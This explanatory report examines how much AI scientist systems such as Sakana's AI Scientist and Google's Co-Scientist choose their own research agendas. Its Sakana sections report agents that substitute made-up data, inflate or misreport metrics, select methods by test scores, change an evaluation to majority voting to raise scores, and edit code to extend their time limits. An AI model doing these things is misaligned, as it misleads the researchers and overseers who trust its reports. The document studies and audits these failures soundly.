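# AI scientist systems and whether they set their own research agendas

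## What is an AI scientist system, and what does setting a research agenda involve?

An AI scientist system is software that uses AI to carry out several stages of a research project, from a hypothesis to a written result. The systems given this name since 2024 run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some work entirely on a computer, running machine-learning experiments or analysing existing data. Others propose experiments that people or robots then perform in a laboratory. The label covers systems that differ greatly in how much of the research they decide for themselves. Setting a research agenda means choosing what to study, in what order, and what to continue or abandon as results arrive. A system can do much scientific work without making any of these choices.

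### How the software works

A language model is a neural network, a set of many simple connected units, trained to predict text. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Training adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). With enough text, the model learns patterns general enough to let it answer questions, reason through problems and write code.

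On its own, a language model only turns one piece of text into another. Developers make it into an agent by giving it a goal and running it in a loop, where it chooses an action such as a web search or a short program, receives the result, and chooses again. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are its scaffold. People can write decisions into the scaffold before a run begins. For example, a programmer who codes the agent to produce twenty ideas and keep the one with the highest novelty score has decided how it selects ideas, even if no one intervenes during the run.

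An AI scientist system, in the common, broad sense of the term, consists of one or more agents that work on several stages of research. Ross King, who led the building of an early robot scientist, uses the term more strictly. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves it for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them based on the results. He excludes assistants that work under close human direction, "agentic" systems that carry out computational workflows, and self-driving laboratories that search a defined experimental space. By his classification, the best-known system, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, is an agentic system and not an AI Scientist. This report uses the broad sense because it covers all the systems whose independence is in dispute.

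Research projects go through much the same stages whoever does them. Someone chooses a field, reads earlier work, picks a question and proposes a hypothesis, which is an answer that a test could show to be wrong. The researcher then plans and runs the experiment, analyses the data, writes a paper and sends it to reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist as going through nearly the same stages, except that the user specifies the field. The stages are commonly split into ideation, which ends with a written proposal, and execution, which runs from implementing the idea to writing up the results. In a closed loop, the results also inform the next hypothesis and experiment, so the sequence repeats.

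### Before language models

Attempts to automate parts of this sequence go back to the 1960s, when a group at Stanford University began DENDRAL. The program worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which list the masses of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks up a sample. A user supplied the spectrum and the chemical formula, and DENDRAL ranked the possible structures. *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, describes a trial in which rules taken from chemists cut 698 possible structures to three, with the correct one first. DENDRAL only chose among answers to a problem that people had set. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s, had no set problem. Lenat gave it about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and 250 rules of thumb. It kept a literal agenda, which Lenat describes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*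 as a priority queue of small tasks, each with reasons why it looked plausible. The program carried out the task with the best reasons and added any new tasks that came up. Within an hour it had rediscovered the natural numbers and the theorem that every whole number above one splits into primes in only one way. But Lenat had chosen both the starting concepts and the rules for what counted as interesting, and AM's performance declined as it moved away from them. It found no mathematics new to the world on its own. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, judged that AM's "seeming promise" had not come true.

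Adam, the robot scientist that King's group in Wales brought into service at the end of 2005, added physical experiments. It searched for the genes behind certain yeast enzymes that biologists knew to exist but could not match to a gene. Adam compared yeast genes with those of other organisms to propose candidates, selected the yeast strains and nutrients to test each one, grew the cultures with robotic equipment, and interpreted the growth curves. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, of which Adam confirmed 12. Manual experiments verified three of those conclusions, and literature searches found evidence for six more. Adam was also wrong once, about a gene that contributes to a regulatory enzyme, because its model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation. King calls Adam the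 first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment, but it could investigate only one type of question, about one organism, and only by measuring growth.

### Five decisions

AM chose its next topic but never tested anything against the physical world, while Adam ran real experiments on a type of question its builders had fixed. Calling both "autonomous" hides this difference, so the systems need to be compared on each decision separately.

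Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three such decisions: which area to work in, which particular question to pursue there, and which of the finished outputs to show to others. The reason for the split was that, in demonstrations of earlier systems, people still chose where to look and what to show, even where the software did nearly everything in between. Lu and colleagues, for instance, filtered The AI Scientist's most promising outputs by hand at each stage before they submitted three papers for review. Two more decisions fall between the question and the report, which makes five:

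- the research area, such as sleep or battery materials
- the specific question within that area
- the experiments or analyses that are to answer it
- whether to continue, change direction or stop as results come in
- which results to report

There is no sharp line between the first two, setting the area and setting the question. An area like "sleep" leaves a system many questions to choose from, while "sleep loss and word recall in night-shift nurses" leaves hardly any. A person who claims to have set only the area may therefore have set most of the question too.

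The decision to continue or stop is easy to overlook because in many systems it involves no judgment, and the scaffold ends the run after a set number of rounds or hours. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system that treats this decision separately. SAGA proposes objectives, searches for solutions that meet them, analyses the outcome and proposes new objectives. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists can accept or revise each new objective and each analysis. In "semi-pilot" mode, SAGA sets the objectives itself, but scientists read the progress reports and guide the choice to continue, stop or change course. In "autopilot" mode, nobody intervenes. Because the same system can make the decision itself in one mode and leave it to people in another, any claim about a system's independence has to specify how it was run.

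Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing about laboratory robotics in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, give a similar list. They ask who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles physical execution and recovery from faults, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The last question belongs with reporting. Physical execution differs from the other items because a system could leave all the lab work to human technicians and still direct the research, much as the head of a laboratory does.

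Of the five decisions, only three make up the agenda itself, namely which area to work in, which question to ask, and whether to continue or stop. A system that designs excellent experiments for someone else's question has shown research skill but has not set an agenda. The choice of what to report mostly affects what outsiders can learn about the other four decisions.

### From bounded assistance to sustained autonomy

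AI scientist systems range from bounded assistance to sustained autonomy. In bounded assistance, a system works on a goal that people set, within fixed limits of time and scope, and people judge the output. A system with sustained autonomy chooses and revises its own research direction over a long period without human guidance. Most systems fall between the two. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) also treats research assistants and research agents as points on a continuum, partly because products sold as assistants have taken on more and more of an agent's work.

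Several authors have divided this range into numbered levels. King defines six, and at Level 3 a system selects and runs experiments within a question that people have defined. At Level 4 it forms subsidiary questions within a broad human-defined domain, and it can identify important problems for itself only at Level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an openly released language model, grades the use of AI in building AI and draws the same line between its top two levels, at "autonomous objective formation".

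The same level can mean different things on different scales, though. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the original version of The AI Scientist at L4 for operational autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, places the same system at L2 on a scale from L0 to L4, because people keep the authority to verify and accept what it produces. The two surveys could agree about what the software does, since they measure different things, but readers can't tell from a number alone what was measured. A single number can also hide differences within one project. In *ZGCM-1*'s own ratings, AI reached L4 in running experiments but only L2 in designing model architectures and learning algorithms. King adds that a level doesn't measure merit, since a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

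The surveys agree more about where systems stood in 2026. *AutoResearch AI* finds that bounded assistance and human-verified execution dominate. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that 21 of 24 runnable systems had at least one disclosed point where people could step in. The other three ran from end to end once someone had started them, though that person may still have chosen the task.

A system can run unattended for a long time without setting its own research agenda. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes an agent that works for hours to days at the highest level of autonomy. The researcher still provides the idea and a plan that sets out goals, metrics, constraints and the approaches already tried, then checks in occasionally to adjust the priorities. The guide also warns that such an agent may stay on an unproductive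 path for too long, so some runs are long because the system is bad at deciding when to stop. Adam's experiments typically took four days, and it was designed to need people only to supply yeast strains and consumables, yet every experiment addressed a question its builders had set. Xu and colleagues also caution that a count of unattended hours leaves out the human work before and after, such as building the apparatus and confirming the findings.

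A short run can also include a large share of the agenda-setting. For example, a system could survey a field, pick a neglected question in twenty minutes and hand the work to a human team. A long run is evidence of sustained autonomy only if the system keeps choosing the direction throughout.

### An invented example: sleep and memory

Suppose a paper appears on sleep spindles, short bursts of brain activity during sleep, and memory. It draws on three public datasets in which volunteers learned pairs of words in the evening, slept with electrodes on their scalps, and took a recall test in the morning. In two of the datasets, people with more spindles remembered more pairs. In the third there was no relation. The paper could have come about in either of these ways:

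| Decision | The system makes one decision | The system makes all five |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A psychologist has studied sleep and memory for years | Told only to do worthwhile research with public data, the system compares several fields and picks sleep and memory |
| Question | She asks whether spindles predict recall | It starts with daytime naps, then settles on spindles |
| Experiments | The system selects the datasets and the statistical tests | The system selects the datasets and the statistical tests |
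| Continuing or stopping | She calls a halt after the third dataset | It drops naps because too few volunteers took them, and ends the spindle work after the third dataset |
| Reporting | She decides to include the failed result | It decides to include the failed result |

The two papers could match word for word, because a methods section describes what was done with the data and seldom records who decided to do it. To tell the cases apart, a reader would need to know what instructions the system received, which questions it rejected, and how many other runs there were.

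Readers who don't know that count can misjudge both the finding and the system. Suppose that in a third version the system makes every decision except the last, while the psychologist runs it twenty times and chooses the most striking paper to publish. If spindles were unrelated to memory, and each run independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one positive paper would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers would see one positive result and no sign of the other nineteen runs.

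Even the version with all five decisions falls short of sustained autonomy, because a person wrote the opening instruction and paid for the computing, and the work lasted for only one project. Stronger evidence would be the system returning to the dataset that failed, or giving up spindles for something better, in later projects, and still making such choices months later with nobody steering it.

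## How does Sakana's AI Scientist turn a topic into a paper?

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in August 2024 and a second version in April 2025. Both versions take a topic in machine learning and produce finished papers with figures and references, using only experiments that run entirely on a computer. The first version needs a person to write a small working program, called a template, which the system then modifies. The second version writes its own program and tries many variants of it.

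### Starting from a template

A template contains an experiment that already runs, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, along with code for drawing graphs and a blank paper in conference format. For *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prepared templates for three topics and gave the system one or two seed ideas for each to show what a proposal should look like.

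The system then builds an archive of ideas by prompting a language model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" and propose variations or extensions of ideas already in the archive. Each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. As a separate check on novelty, the model runs up to ten rounds of queries on Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and the system discards ideas that look too similar to published work.

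For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider plans up to five experiments and edits the template to run them in turn. If the code crashes or runs past a two-hour limit, Aider gets the error message and has up to four more attempts. After each experiment, it writes notes in a journal and revises the plan for the next one, so every project contains a small closed loop. It then fills in the blank paper section by section from the journal, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references.

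The 2024 paper also describes a larger loop, in which finished papers and their review scores return to the archive and shape the next ideas. That would come closer to a research agenda, since the system could move away from a line of work that had scored badly. Lu and colleagues instead generated all the ideas before any reviews came in, so that they could run the projects in parallel. Average review scores did not fall, which suggests that the feedback would have contributed little. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, still describes having the system build on its own discoveries as a goal for further research.

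A run of about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and each paper cost $10 to $15. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the best results of the four language models tested. On the template for diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, 49 of its 51 ideas passed the novelty check and 38 became complete papers. The system's own reviewer gave these papers an average score of 3.8, compared with about 6 for papers accepted at a top conference.

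One of the 38 proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail. The language model rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty. The code ran, the numbers in the main table matched the logs, and the error fell by 12.8% on one dataset. But because of a coding mistake, the fine-detail branch did not work as the paper described. The paper also named the wrong graphics processors and reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues suspected that the method helped for a different reason from the one the paper gave. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works.

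Researchers outside Sakana got worse results. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the first version look for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. A third-year undergraduate wrote a template around one standard algorithm and one set of film ratings, and the team supplied two seed ideas. The system added ten more and labelled all twelve novel, including the two seeds, which the team knew were not new, and micro-batching, a well-known technique. Coding errors kept five of the twelve experiments from running. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one, the experiment should have compared several values of a setting, but the code kept it at 2. Each manuscript cost about $6 and took 3.5 hours of human work, much of it spent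 writing the template.

Beel and colleagues ran these tests with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, on a single topic, so the crashes and invented numbers are a poor guide to what newer models would do. Two other findings concern the scaffold, and a better model would not remove them. The system depended on the template, and Aider's first round of edits added only about 8% to its length on average, with later rounds adding less. The scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility also had no effect on what happened next. Only the yes-or-no novelty label did. So the system did not rank its ideas at all, and simply ran whatever got through a keyword search. (How well language models judge novelty, compared with experts, is a separate matter.)

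### Searching a tree of experiments

The second version does without the template. As Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe it, the system first writes proposals that resemble the abstract of a paper, and it searches the literature while it writes them. Each chosen proposal then goes through four stages:

1. In the preliminary investigation, the system writes a simple version of the experiment. The stage ends when a prototype runs.
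2. In hyperparameter tuning, it adjusts settings such as how fast the network learns. The stage ends when training is stable and the code has run on at least two datasets.
3. In "research agenda execution", it carries out the main experiments until the computing budget runs out.
4. In the ablation studies, it removes or changes one component at a time to see which ones matter, again until the budget runs out.

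Despite its name, the third stage carries out a plan that already exists. It does not choose what to study.

Within each stage, the system builds a tree in which each node is one attempt at the experiment. A node stores the plan, the code, the results, the graphs and some automated criticism. A language model writes the plan and the code, and the scaffold runs the code. If the code fails, the scaffold marks the node as buggy and saves the error message. If it succeeds, the system graphs the results, and a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, checks the graphs. A node also counts as buggy if its graphs have missing labels or are misleading. A non-buggy node can still contain a badly designed experiment, because it only has to have code that runs and graphs that pass inspection.

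The scaffold then picks several nodes to expand in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node, which the model tries to repair. Otherwise it picks a non-buggy node to improve, based on a language model's ranking of the candidates by performance, training behavior and graph quality. Each repair or improvement becomes a new node attached to the old one. At the end of a stage, a model selects the most promising node as the root of the next stage's tree, and the system abandons the rest. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random starting values to measure how much the results vary. A node can run for up to an hour, and a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

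Lu and colleagues (2026) publish part of a real tree. The topic was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but misleading clue. The system's hypothesis was that a network would take fewer shortcuts if training slowed down the weights that learn fastest. In the root node, the system built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was correlated with the digit, so that a network could rely on colour and ignore shape. In other nodes, it tuned the strength of the slowing, fixed a crash during training, and rebalanced the data so that no combination of colour and digit was empty. It then moved on to photographs, first from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and later from Waterbirds, in which the background gives a misleading clue to the type of bird. In the last stage, it varied settings such as the strength of the slowing penalty and the length of the warm-up period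 before the penalty applied.

This looks like a sensible sequence from a toy problem to harder ones, and the system did much of the work itself. However, it may not have found the two photograph collections, CelebA and Waterbirds, on its own. The system normally downloads data from Hugging Face, a public repository, but Lu and colleagues list both collections among the exceptions. For data from elsewhere, their method has a person download the files and add instructions to the prompt. Every node in the tree pursued the same hypothesis. The search can drop a variant of the code, but none of the four stages has a rule for dropping the idea and taking up another.

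### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025 the team submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, collects negative and unexpected results, which suited the system because a failed method is an acceptable finding there. The organisers agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers might come from AI but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper, because the field had no agreed rules for publishing AI-generated papers.

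The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse. The original proposal included translation and other real-world language tasks, but the finished paper used only artificial arithmetic expressions, and the reviewers asked for broader tests. When the team read the code, it found a more serious problem that the reviewers had not raised. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so many of the test questions could have appeared in training. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop, but judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

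One acceptance out of three is weak evidence about the system's usual quality, because this workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each paper independently has a probability *p* of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three gets in is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That is 97% for papers of ordinary quality at this venue (*p* = 0.7), and still 49% for a much weaker system (*p* = 0.2). The test did show for the first time that a paper with no human edits to its code or text can satisfy workshop reviewers.

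### Did the filtering change only the cost?

Besides naming the theme, people steered the system's ideas and chose among its results. They first gave it the workshop's own description, and it returned about twenty ideas, all on core machine-learning topics. They wanted something more applied, so they changed the prompt to ask for uses in areas such as farming, finance and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second, ran each several times with different random seeds, read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* describes the human role only as providing the topic and selecting the papers.

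Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering does not weaken their result, because without it the same papers would have appeared unchanged, along with others, at a greater total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare the team to a professor who reviews many students' work and decides what is ready to submit.

This argument is right about the text of the accepted paper, because choosing a manuscript doesn't change its wording. But it doesn't cover the changed prompt. The second batch of ideas existed only because people saw the first and wanted something different. One of the three submissions came from that batch, though probably not the accepted paper, whose topic belongs to core machine learning.

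The filtering also hides how often the system fails. The team selected manuscripts partly on whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, and several members read many manuscripts and checked their code. People therefore supplied a kind of quality control that the system lacked. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and left the success rate for later work. King argues that evaluations of such systems should also cover how much human scientific work remains hidden in the result. Here that work included selecting and checking the manuscripts, even though nobody edited the text.

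Citing cost as the reason for human selection weakens the case that the system sets its own agenda. If the team had used five seeds per idea, three ideas would have needed 15 runs and all forty would have needed 200, each lasting up to 15 hours or more. Somebody has to decide which ideas are worth the money, and a system that can avoid human selection only by running every idea has not made that decision itself.

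### An automated reviewer with a different kind of error

Sakana's team built a model judge, the Automated Reviewer, to score hundreds of papers without asking people to read them. In the 2026 version, a language model called o4-mini writes five separate reviews of a paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model then acts as the chair and combines the reviews into a score from 1 to 10 and a decision. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on ICLR papers whose acceptance decisions were public. They considered papers from 2025 separately because o4-mini could not have seen them in training. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

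| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. These shares are 0.83 and 0.48 for the Automated Reviewer on the 2025 papers, and 0.48 and 0.83 for the human reviewers, so both average about 0.66. Sakana AI concludes from such figures that the reviewer "matches human performance", but the two tend to err in opposite directions. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human committees rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. Lu and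 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also inexact because the two sets of papers came from different conferences.

Accepting bad papers matters most when good ones are rare, as they are when an AI scientist system produces many weak papers and a few decent ones. If 10 out of 100 papers deserved acceptance, then at the 2025 error rates the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the other 90. A human committee would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others.

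The direction of the reviewer's error can change with the model it runs on. When Beel and colleagues tested the 2024 version, which ran on GPT-4o, on ten papers written by people, it rejected nine, including four that human reviewers had accepted. The one it accepted had been rejected by human reviewers. It also rejected all seven manuscripts from their own experiment but missed the most serious faults. Ten papers are too few for a firm estimate, but scores from different versions of the reviewer may not be comparable. In its account of Agent Laboratory, another system that writes machine-learning papers, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that automated self-evaluation tends to overestimate research quality compared with human reviewers.

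Two of the main claims in the 2026 paper rest on the Automated Reviewer. Its scores rise with the release date of the language model inside The AI Scientist, from GPT-4 to the models of mid-2025, which Sakana AI calls a "clear scaling law". They also rise as the tree search gets more nodes, although those averages stay between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, and constant leniency would not create an upward trend on its own. The trend would be misleading if newer models were improving faster at whatever else raises the scores, such as smooth writing and confident framing, than at research. The reviewer is given only the paper, not the code, so it has little means of distinguishing better research from better presentation.

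There is some evidence that the scores reflect more than style. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, compared the reviewer's scores with measured performance across 70 automated projects on five tasks and found a correlation of 0.44. Better results tended to get better reviews, but performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the papers ranked. Newer models' papers seem to score higher with this reviewer partly because they contain better results. It is still unknown how many more of those papers would satisfy expert reviewers, since the team sent only three to experts.

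### Errors that the paper does not show

The overlap between training and test data in the workshop paper was found only because someone read the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) systematically examined such hidden errors in Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered answers. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a secret rule would accept or reject a string of coloured shapes.

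Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose datasets by offering them 20 of varying difficulty, under meaningless names, and asking for a selection of four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose evenly across the levels of difficulty when it had only the names. When it also had the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, the share of its choices in the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

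In another test, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data, so that an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system had done so, but The AI Scientist still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In these runs it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and its papers did not always mention this. It was also asked to use two specified metrics, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and substituted others.

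The clearest result is that The AI Scientist uses test scores to decide which experiments to carry forward. In machine learning, researchers should choose a method by its results on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave the system's selection step five finished candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and it chose the top one 82% of the time. When they reversed only the test scores, it chose that candidate 32% of the time and the one with the worst training and validation results, which it had never picked before, 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. A system that selects this way will tend to report methods that scored well on the test data by chance, so its papers will overstate how well its methods work.

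To find out whether a reader could catch these faults, the researchers collected 200 projects for each of four types of error, half with the error and half without, and had a language model audit them. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The workshop reviewers and the Automated Reviewer also had only the paper. Given the logs and code as well, the model was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the error. The researchers had planted some of the errors by hand, and an expert might do better than this model with either set of materials.

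Later work suggests that this kind of audit helps people too. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) presents a research system that saves its records at regular checkpoints, and audit agents that trace claims through those records and reproduce analyses. Scientists who worked with these agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand.

### Why the successor brings people back in

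In October 2026 Sakana released The Agentic Scientist, which its developers offer both as a partner for researchers and as a system that can run by itself. Lange and colleagues give two reasons for involving people. Fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius", so their ideas do not range widely enough. They also tend towards hill-climbing, repeatedly making small changes that raise the score, and so may do little more than tune settings. The developers think autonomous runs can screen many directions with few resources, and that human steering turns the best of them into verified findings.

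A project starts from a task specification, which includes a working program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. People can write the specification themselves or have an agent draft it from a short brief. One agent then proposes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, a checklist the experiment must satisfy. That agent cannot run anything, and a second agent carries out the experiment. Further agents add comparisons and ablations, write the paper and check its claims against the data. Both earlier versions searched the literature when generating ideas, but this one searches it only when writing the paper, so it may spend a whole project on something already known.

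The main example of people and the system working together is a paper at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. People chose the topic, Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through the layers. They also set the objective, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, one of which ruled out any hidden use of backpropagation. The system extended Error Diffusion from two categories to many and found several changes that made training more stable. The resulting method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on a harder set of small photographs. People then took the best version into reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and prepared the new test environments.

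Before submission, the people involved checked the code, the figures and every reference. They removed citations that did not support the text, and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" its rival to say that it "performs on par". They inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length, and another 32.8% after the reviews. The paper received a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and earned a talk at the main conference. The main conference has a higher standard than the 2025 workshop, but people did far more of the work this time, so the two acceptances do not show that the system became more independent.

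Lange and colleagues also report projects that ran without human steering. In one, the system started from a published method for loading documents into a language model, and the method's code. The method mixed up facts from different parts of a long document. The system traced the problem to the way the method merged those parts without regard to the question. A new merging rule, with two smaller changes, raised accuracy to 98%, while none of the system's other approaches had exceeded 52%. This diagnosis went beyond tuning settings, although so far it applies only to an artificial retrieval task. People had still chosen the method to improve, the score to maximise and the time limit. In a second project, on training a model to solve mathematics problems, test accuracy rose from 48% to as much as 68%, but the gains came from combining techniques that others had already published.

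The mathematics project also showed how much depends on the instructions. In two of three runs with one combination of agent and model, the agent changed the evaluation to take a majority vote over several attempts instead of using a single attempt, which raises the score without improving the training. The task description had not ruled this out, neither the evaluator nor the rubrics caught it, and people found it only in a manual audit. The first AI Scientist had done something similar in 2024, when it edited its own code to extend its time limits. Lange and colleagues conclude that writing precise specifications and auditing the results become central research skills. The software cannot yet write such specifications reliably, since its drafting agent handles simple tasks but can fail to turn a brief for a larger one into a working project.

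### Who made the five decisions

People chose the area every time, and the software had the most freedom in designing experiments. Stopping was mostly a matter of fixed limits.

| Decision | First version, 2024 | Workshop papers, 2025 | ALIFE paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | People, through the template | People, through the workshop theme and a changed prompt | People |
| Question | The system, close to the template and the seed ideas | The system proposed about forty, and people picked three | People set the objective, and the system proposed mechanisms within it |
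| Experiments | The system, up to five per idea | The system, within four fixed stages | The system, on benchmarks and under rules that people chose |
| Continuing or stopping | Fixed limits in the scaffold | Stopping rules and budgets within each run, while people decided which ideas to run at all | A fixed budget for the search, while people decided to move on to reinforcement learning |
| Reporting | The system wrote the papers, and people picked ten to present | The system chose what went into each paper, and people chose which papers to submit | The system wrote a draft, and people corrected its claims and submitted it |

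## How does Google's Co-Scientist generate hypotheses, and what did laboratory tests show?

Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini language models, takes a research goal from a scientist and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. It leaves the experiments to people, whereas The AI Scientist spends most of a run on them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe the system and test it on three biomedical problems. *Nature* published their paper alongside one on Robin, FutureHouse's system for biology. A press release for the two papers, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), presents both systems as assistants that keep a scientist in the loop.

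### From a goal to a ranked list

The scientist writes the goal in ordinary language. It can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and can include constraints such as the techniques available in a laboratory. The system turns the goal into a plan that lists the constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe.

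A Supervisor agent then fills a queue with tasks and assigns them to six specialised agents:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. It also simulates debates among experts and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
- The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick first review without any tools removes obvious failures. Later reviews search the literature, split the hypothesis into assumptions and check each one separately, or go through the proposed mechanism step by step to see where it might fail.
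- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps a rating for each.
- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can group related ideas and remove duplicates.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses. It adds the result as a new entry and leaves the original in place, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea.
- The Meta-review agent looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates, and writes the final overview.

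The agents work in parallel, in no fixed order. The Supervisor tracks how many hypotheses still need review and whether new ideas or reworked ones are doing better, then shifts computing towards whatever seems most useful. It also decides when to end the run. None of this retrains the language model. Instead, the system adds the Meta-review agent's feedback to the other agents' prompts. For example, if most reviews of a drug mention that it cannot pass from the blood into the brain but some miss this, the added feedback has the Reflection agent check for it every time.

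The Reflection agent relies heavily on literature search to judge novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that were already in print, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with search. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), adds that the system spends most of its computing on checking hypotheses and can consult specialised databases of drugs and proteins.

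During a run, the scientist can change the goal, review hypotheses, or enter their own ideas, which the system then ranks against its own. At the end, they receive the ranked list of hypotheses, an overview of promising directions, and the names of specialists to consult.

### How the tournament works

The Ranking agent rates hypotheses using Elo, a rating system from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. It does this through a debate of several turns if both rank highly, and in a single step if they don't. The system favours matches between similar hypotheses, and gives newer and higher-ranked ones more matches.

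The ratings before a match give each hypothesis an expected score, which is its estimated chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After the match, an idea's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected probability of a win, and K limits how far one result can move a rating. Suppose an idea rated 1,200 meets one rated 1,400. The 200-point difference gives the lower-rated idea an E of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about a 24% chance of winning. If K is 32, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and lowers the other idea's rating by the same amount. A loss lowers its rating by only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

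In this standard form, each match moves points from one hypothesis to the other, so the average stays at 1,200 regardless of the ideas' quality. A rating therefore reflects how often a language model preferred a hypothesis to others in the same tournament. It has no fixed relation to the chance that the hypothesis is true, and a rating of 1,400 may mean quite different things in different tournaments.

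### Do higher ratings mean better ideas?

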